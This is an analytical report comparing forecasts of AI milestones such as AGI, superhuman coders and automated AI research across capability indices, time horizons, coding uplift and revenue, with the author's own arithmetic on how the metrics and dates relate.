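When Epoch AI launched the index, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points. The index values below apply that rate to the time-horizon thresholds from earlier forecasts. They are this report's own calculations, which start from GPT-5's 138-minute horizon at 150 points and assume that an 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

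| Threshold | Doublings above GPT-5 | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month at 50% (METR's marker) | 6.2 | 181 |
| 1.5 work-months at 80% (Jurkovic, superhuman coder) | 9.1 | 195 |
| One work-year at 80% (Kokotajlo, AC) | 12.1 | 210 |
| 125 work-years at 80% (Lifland, AC) | 19.1 | 245 |

A score of 180 would therefore correspond to roughly a one-month horizon at 50% success. The two AC thresholds are 35 points apart, or two and a half years of progress at 14 points a year, so the conversion leaves the original disagreement unchanged. It also adds its own error, since Lifland's threshold falls to 236 if a horizon doubling takes 4.5 points, as the paper's line implies. All four values are far outside the data, because the fit covered horizons of a few hours at most.

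The conversion can also introduce unit errors. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and reported a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 2,800 hours for an ability of 4.5, which is 17 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. At 40 working hours a week, it is 70 weeks, or 1.4 work-years (own arithmetic). A reader who took the 17 weeks as work-weeks would understate the forecast by two doublings.

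Revenue is the remaining candidate, and the easiest to relate to the economy. If frontier AI revenue grows 4.1-fold a year while the index gains 14 points, each tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to 23 points. Revenue of $100 trillion would then correspond to an index of roughly 235 to 240, about 85 points above the frontier of late 2025 (own arithmetic). But this calculation only divides one trend by another, which gives a steady ratio for any two quantities that rise steadily, even if neither affects the other. A price cut or a new product can also change revenue without any change in ability. Forecasts that combine the two measures need a reason to expect the ratio to hold.

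### An index that ends at AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds the milestone into the scale, so no separate anchor is needed. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and sets that level at 100%. The abilities it measures come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from about a century of human test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, which graders award by testing the AI on specified tasks.

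| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, so a straight line reaches 100% in early 2029, but the scores for individual abilities do not support that date. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored no higher than GPT-4. Working memory gained two points and at that rate would need until late 2032 to gain the other six (own arithmetic). A system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100%, so the date depends on the slowest one, and two models are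 far too few to predict when an ability that has not improved will start to.

Below 100%, the total depends on the weights. With equal weights, a point for reaction time counts as much as a point for reasoning. GPT-5 would score 68% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics together made up half of the total, and 46% if they made up a tenth. Taking the weakest ability as the score would give both models 0% (own arithmetic). Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

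*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the framework leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from the 16 broad abilities in the underlying theory, which gives them zero weight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival AGI definitions, separates the theory, which psychologists developed with no stake in AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. The audit also finds that the definition does not state whether answering well when prompted is enough, which matters for any milestone that involves working without supervision.

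Reaching 100% would not determine when the other milestones arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. They list an AI that can carry out all of AI research as a separate type that could arrive before or after AGI, so a superhuman AI researcher has no fixed place on their scale.

### Whether the intervals are real

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This property comes from the S-curve in the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% is one unit of progress, and so is going from 88% to 95%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with ability, the second gain would count for less than a third of the first (own arithmetic). Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868 against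 0.864), so the data do not show which intervals are right.

The choice of scale hardly matters for ranking models. It matters more for a forecast, because "14 points a year" is a constant rate only on the chosen scale. The index has risen roughly in a straight line since 2024 while time horizons have risen exponentially, though both describe largely the same models. A forecaster therefore cannot use the shape of either curve as evidence that progress is steady or explosive.

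Changes in the set of benchmarks can also change the index's trend. The tests that replace saturated benchmarks tend to cover whatever companies are training their newest models to do. Ho and colleagues found that frontier growth sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Reasoning models arrived later that year, along with many new mathematics and coding tests, so part of the speed-up could come from the tests. Their detector also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Its result is therefore weak evidence on its own, although growth in METR's time horizons sped up at about the same time.

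Errors in the tests create a different problem near the top. If faulty questions limit a benchmark to 92%, a perfect model appears to have room to improve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimates ceilings of 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 94% for MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Deliberate training on the tests seems to have distorted the index less. Ho and colleagues found abilities only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on others. That gap equals less than three months of progress (own arithmetic) and could be due to chance.

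### How much one number explains

The index is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed a single factor, g, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Krakauer did this for language models and also cites an earlier factor analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI.

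| Data | Share of variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% |
| Krakauer, 4 benchmarks, 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% |
| Krakauer, 4 benchmarks, 4 models from September 2024 on | 64% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 12 benchmarks, 591 models | 66% |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| People, typical batteries of mental tests | 40–60% |

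The highest shares come from a handful of older benchmarks. Epoch AI's data are more varied, and it had to estimate many missing scores, so its lower figure is probably more accurate for current models. Krakauer reads the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. He may be right, but he says he has too little data to confirm the change. Four models allow at most three separate factors, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even in random scores (own arithmetic).

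Differences in release date inflate all the correlations between AI benchmarks. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores rise together even if the skills have nothing else in common. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and cautioned that wide ranges of release dates push such figures up. HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, are both common measures of a model's general ability, but their scores were almost unrelated in Krakauer's data (a correlation of 0.04).

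The second factor in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline significant, but interpretable. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks and poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves all their skills. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but companies improve them all together because customers want them all and companies can pay for the training.

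The index would follow the same straight line whether ability is deep or contingent, but a threshold on it would mean different things. If ability is deep, a model at 210 should also be good at things that no benchmark covers, such as choosing research directions, and one value could stand for a milestone. If it is contingent, the index predicts only the skills that companies have worked on, and two models at 210 could differ in whether they can replace a coding staff. Claude's profile and the companies' heavy spending on specialised training data suggest that ability is contingent, though Epoch AI considers the evidence from Claude weak. A better test would be whether the index predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no company had trained on. Outsiders would struggle to build one because they do not know what the models saw in training.

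## Why different metrics give different dates

Forecasters who distrust time horizons and capability indices can place the same milestones on other scales, such as how much AI speeds up people's work, how much money it earns, or what share of AI research it does. The table lists forecasts on all these scales in order of publication, along with what each forecaster held fixed.

| Milestone | Metric | Forecast | Date | Held fixed |
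|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of one work-month | Time horizon | METR, 2025 | around 2030 | Doubling time |
| SC | Benchmarks and gaps | Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | early 2028 (own arithmetic) | Size of each gap |
| AGI | Effective compute, in the economic model GATE | Epoch AI, 2025 | 2034 | Link between compute and automation |
| Revenue of $100 trillion | Revenue | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | end of 2031 | 4.1-fold growth a year |
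| 99% of AI research automated | Share automated | METR, February 2026 | 2032 | Shape of the automation curve |
| AC | Time horizon | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Each forecaster's threshold |
| AC | Coding uplift, simple model | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | May 2028 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 |
| AC | Time horizon, uplift and revenue together | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | No deliberate slowdown |
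| SAR | Research taste | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| SAR | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | late 2027 | Recent trend |
| SAR | Self-reported labour uplift | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | mid-2028 | Exponential growth |
| SAR | Measured speed-up of AI progress | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | February 2027 | The AI Futures Model's structure |

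The date for benchmarks and gaps assumes that AI saturated RE-Bench in mid-2026 and adds Lifland's gaps, shortened for AI's help with research.

In November the AI Futures Project moved its main forecast from AC to the harder SAR, yet its dates were still earlier than those Lifland and Halstead had given for AC in August. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times (own arithmetic: 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. For the February 2027 date, the group kept the old model and discarded every simulated run that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up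 in November 2026.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR spent about 15 hours building a smaller version of the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons, because he suspects that they are too poorly defined to show how quickly their doublings get easier. The model has two equations:

**yearly gain in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)**

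**f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))**

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which that share reaches one half, and v sets how fast it rises from there. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so once AI does 90% of the research tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute, respectively, add to research output, and β sets how quickly software becomes harder to improve.

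Kwa drew the parameters from ranges that he calls educated guesses. In the middle of those ranges, AI did 37.5% of the research in January 2026, 1/v was 2.85, and effective compute grew 13-fold a year. The date for 99% follows (own arithmetic, natural logarithms):

- The odds f / (1 − f) must rise from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165, whose logarithm is 5.1.
- The logarithm of effective compute must therefore rise by 5.1 × 2.85 = 14.6, which is a factor of about two million.
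- At 13-fold a year this takes 5.7 years, which leads to September 2031.

The full simulation has a median date of 2032 (Kwa gives both mid-2032 and the end of 2032). It accounts for automation speeding up research, growth in compute and staff slowing after 2029, and software getting harder to improve. The calculation is very sensitive to v. The date would be January 2029 if 1/v were 1.5 and May 2034 if it were 4.2, the two ends of Kwa's range (own arithmetic).

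Three of the assumptions are deliberately conservative: capability never grows superexponentially, AI never automates the last small part of research, and a task that AI does quickly cannot make up for one that it cannot do. A fourth assumption, that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, favours faster progress. Kwa found that this assumption mattered little because the ratio of compute to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

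Extra labour also raises research output much less than proportionally. With middle values, α is about 0.21, so automating 99% of the tasks multiplies labour by 100 but research output by only 2.6 (own arithmetic). Most simulated runs still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, because compute and staff grow too. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. An AI Futures forecaster said the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own views were less certain than its output. He also could not test the model against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

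### Whether uplift narrows the range

Kwa also claimed that rough estimates of uplift would give much tighter forecasts than time horizons. The AI Futures forecaster doubted this, but both agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026.

Kwa compared coding uplift at the start of 2025 and 2026. The AI Futures Model's website put it at 1.6 at the start of 2026. If AI did at most 20% of the work a year earlier, uplift was at most 1.25 then. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6, doubling every 9.5 months or faster. At 9.5 months per doubling, it would reach 19, Kokotajlo's August value for an AC, in about four years (own arithmetic). Kwa took this as evidence against dates as late as 2049, which the AI Futures Model gives if horizon doublings never get easier.

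The forecaster replied that nobody knew present uplift well, or whether it follows such a curve. He then noticed that the website was out of date and should have shown 1.8. That correction shortens the doubling time to 7.1 months and the wait for an AC from 47 months to 33 (own arithmetic).

In May, METR (2026) reported a survey in which people estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project. The table extends each trend from Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 to his AC value of 20. Uplift minus 1 doubles 4.2 times over that range (own arithmetic).

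| Trend | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | AC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, September 2025 to April 2026 | 2 months | April 2027 |
| METR's respondents, March 2025 to March 2026 | 7 months | January 2029 |
| Kwa's comparison of 2025 and 2026 | 9.5 months | December 2029 |
| METR's respondents, forecast to March 2027 | 20 months | November 2033 |

The sceptic's argument is stronger so far. Forecasters agree more closely on the uplift an AC needs than on its time horizon, but they dispute the growth rate, which spreads the dates over more than six years. Some of these trends are also weak. The first Anthropic figure is the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from asking different people. The AI Futures forecasters lengthened the two months to about 3.5 months because the April model was ahead of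 Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo used five months.

The forecast date also depends on the survey's wording. METR's respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. METR had expected speed to overstate value, because people also use a fast tool for work they would otherwise have skipped. Starting from 3 instead of 1.4 brings an AC forward by 2.3 doublings, or almost a year at Kokotajlo's doubling time (own arithmetic).

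In November, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while METR found that overall progress was only about twice as fast. Both could be right, because in Kwa's model 12 times the labour multiplies research output by only 12^0.21, or about 1.7 (own arithmetic). The close match with the AI Futures Project's figure is partly luck, since Kwa's ranges allow anything from 1.3 to 2.4. A forecaster who mistakes labour uplift for a speed-up of progress will be wrong by years.

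A more basic objection, from a reader of the August update, is that a company fires its programmers when AI can work without them, and a large speed-up does not show that it can. In Kwa's model, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work, but the remaining 5% would never get done without people. The AI Futures Model reaches an AC from a high uplift only because its automation curve passes 100%.

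### Revenue

The revenue forecast in the table starts from $20 billion a year in late 2025. Revenue must grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, which at 4.1x a year takes ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 6.0 years, until the end of 2031 (own arithmetic).

Zvi reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take in about $67 billion a year (own arithmetic), which is the table's starting figure for mid-August 2026.

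| Growth a year | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | July 2028 | October 2031 |
| 5-fold | April 2028 | February 2031 |
| 7-fold | January 2028 | May 2030 |
| 10-fold | October 2027 | October 2029 |

At the old growth rate, the new starting point brings the date forward by only about two months, because growth of 4.1-fold a year would have taken revenue from $20 billion to about $50 billion by August. The growth rate affects the date far more. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures forecasters expect this to slow and use a median of 5- to 7-fold.

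In August the forecasters stopped extrapolating revenue over time and instead forecast it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, so going from $67 billion to $100 trillion would take 48 points (own arithmetic). Under this method, if spending on data centres slows, the index and the revenue forecast slow together. The forecasters concede that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

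No revenue figure clearly marks AGI, because revenue measures what customers pay. If AI did half of the world's work but competition pushed its price down to 2% of what people charge, it would earn about $1 trillion a year (own arithmetic: 0.5 × 0.02 × $100 trillion). A much weaker AI that made a billion office workers slightly faster might earn as much. Companies may also keep their best systems to themselves. METR linked the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models, which bring in no sales. A company that had just built a SAR might well use more compute for research and sell less, so its revenue could fall as it reached the milestone.

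### One metric, several kinds of work

Even time horizons alone give different dates for different types of work. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's software horizons, so a software horizon of 16 hours would correspond to a visual one of 10 to 24 minutes. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so AI would reach the same horizon in visual computer use about two years later than in software if horizons double every four months, and three to four years later if they double every seven (own arithmetic).

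The lag hardly affects an AC, which works mostly with text. TED-AI has to do nearly all remote jobs, and people do many of these in graphical programs, so a TED-AI date based on software horizons may be several years too early. Better vision could quickly reduce the lag.

Growth rates can also differ between domains. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, keeps a separate trend for cyber tasks, so forecasters of AI's hacking ability can use that instead of METR's software trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months in one domain and every six in another, the first gains three more doublings in three years, and the ratio between them grows eightfold (own arithmetic).

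### Milestones, slopes and thresholds

Kwa's 2032 and Kokotajlo's May 2028 look like rival answers, but their models are closely related. In Kwa's model uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so uplift minus 1 equals f / (1 − f), the odds that his automation curve describes. When effective compute grows steadily, uplift minus 1 therefore doubles at a constant rate, as in Kokotajlo's simple model. One date can then be turned into the other step by step (own arithmetic, starting from the hand calculation for Kwa's model):

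| Change | Date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's middle values | September 2031 | |
| Stop at an uplift of 20 (95% automated) instead of 100 (99%) | November 2029 | 22 months earlier |
| Doubling time of 5 months instead of 9.2 | February 2028 | 21 months earlier |
| Start from an uplift of 2 in August 2026 | May 2028 | 3 months later |

If the doubling time changes first, it accounts for 31 months and the stopping point for 12.

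Much of the difference in stopping points arises because the forecasts date different milestones, not because the forecasters disagree. Kwa dates the near-complete automation of AI research, while Kokotajlo dates an AI that can replace programmers. Forecasts of the same milestone can also assume different conditions. Until August, some AI Futures forecasters assumed that no government would slow AI down, although the group's documentation implied that the dates allowed for such delays. All three now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so some of the change in their forecasts since April may come from the new condition.

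**Different slopes.** METR's mark of one work-month is the easiest milestone in the first table, but its date is later than all the SAR dates because it is based on the slow trend since 2019. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach one work-month in April 2027 (own arithmetic). The November evidence also allows many slopes. The estimated acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Progress that would take 36 months at the old pace takes 33 months at 1.1, 26 at 1.4, 19 at 1.9 and 12 at 2.9 (own arithmetic). Outsiders cannot easily choose among these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and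 METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

**Different thresholds.** Kokotajlo and Lifland measure AC on the same scale, but their thresholds of one and 125 work-years are almost seven doublings apart. Even a written threshold can be disputed. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is, plausibly because of AI, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. METR's interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values below and above 2.

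People who agree on all three can still differ in how much they trust a short trend. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, accepted that the November evidence pointed to earlier dates, but he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures forecasters think it likely. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought they should have made many of these updates months earlier.

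### Three anchors at once

For the August forecast, each AI Futures author used time horizon, coding uplift and revenue to make three separate estimates of the effective compute an AC needs, ran the model on each estimate, and combined the results with weights. Uplift got the most weight because the level that corresponds to an AC is clearer for uplift than for the other two metrics, and because uplift minus 1 seems to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure, while revenue is only an indirect sign of coding ability.

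Kokotajlo's three anchors gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

Agreement between methods adds more confidence when their errors are independent. If three estimates each have a typical error of 18 months, their average has a typical error of 10 months if the errors are independent, but 16 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.7 (own arithmetic: 18 × √(2.4 / 3)). Kokotajlo's estimates share an author and a model of how compute and research grow. The group concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own. Halstead did the opposite of Kokotajlo and widened his forecast, cutting the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow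 for errors that no anchor would reveal.

Averaging also hides a metric that differs sharply from the others. In early 2026 the group compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found them running at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that revenue was at 80% and uplift at only 17%. In the scenario an AC arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing the 21 months by each pace puts the AC in June 2027 on revenue, December 2027 on the overall score and July 2035 on uplift (own arithmetic). In August the group attributed part of the lag in uplift to its lowered estimate of where uplift started, but added that uplift really is behind the scenario.

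The AI Futures Project combines probability distributions instead of averaging dates. If one method points to 2028 and another to 2040, the average is 2034, which neither method supports, while an equal mixture keeps half the probability around each date. A mixture is useful when forecasters do not know which method is right, provided every method dates the same milestone under the same conditions. METR's one-month mark and SAR are different milestones, so an average of their dates would not be a forecast for either.

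Using several metrics helps most when each can correct a weakness in another. Time horizons are the most measurable of the three, but METR's suite has almost run out of long tasks. Company accounts will still record revenue whatever happens to the tests, and controlled trials could check staff reports of uplift. In August, none of the anchors used a direct measurement of how fast progress inside an AI company was speeding up. Three months later, such a measurement changed the forecasts more than anything else did.
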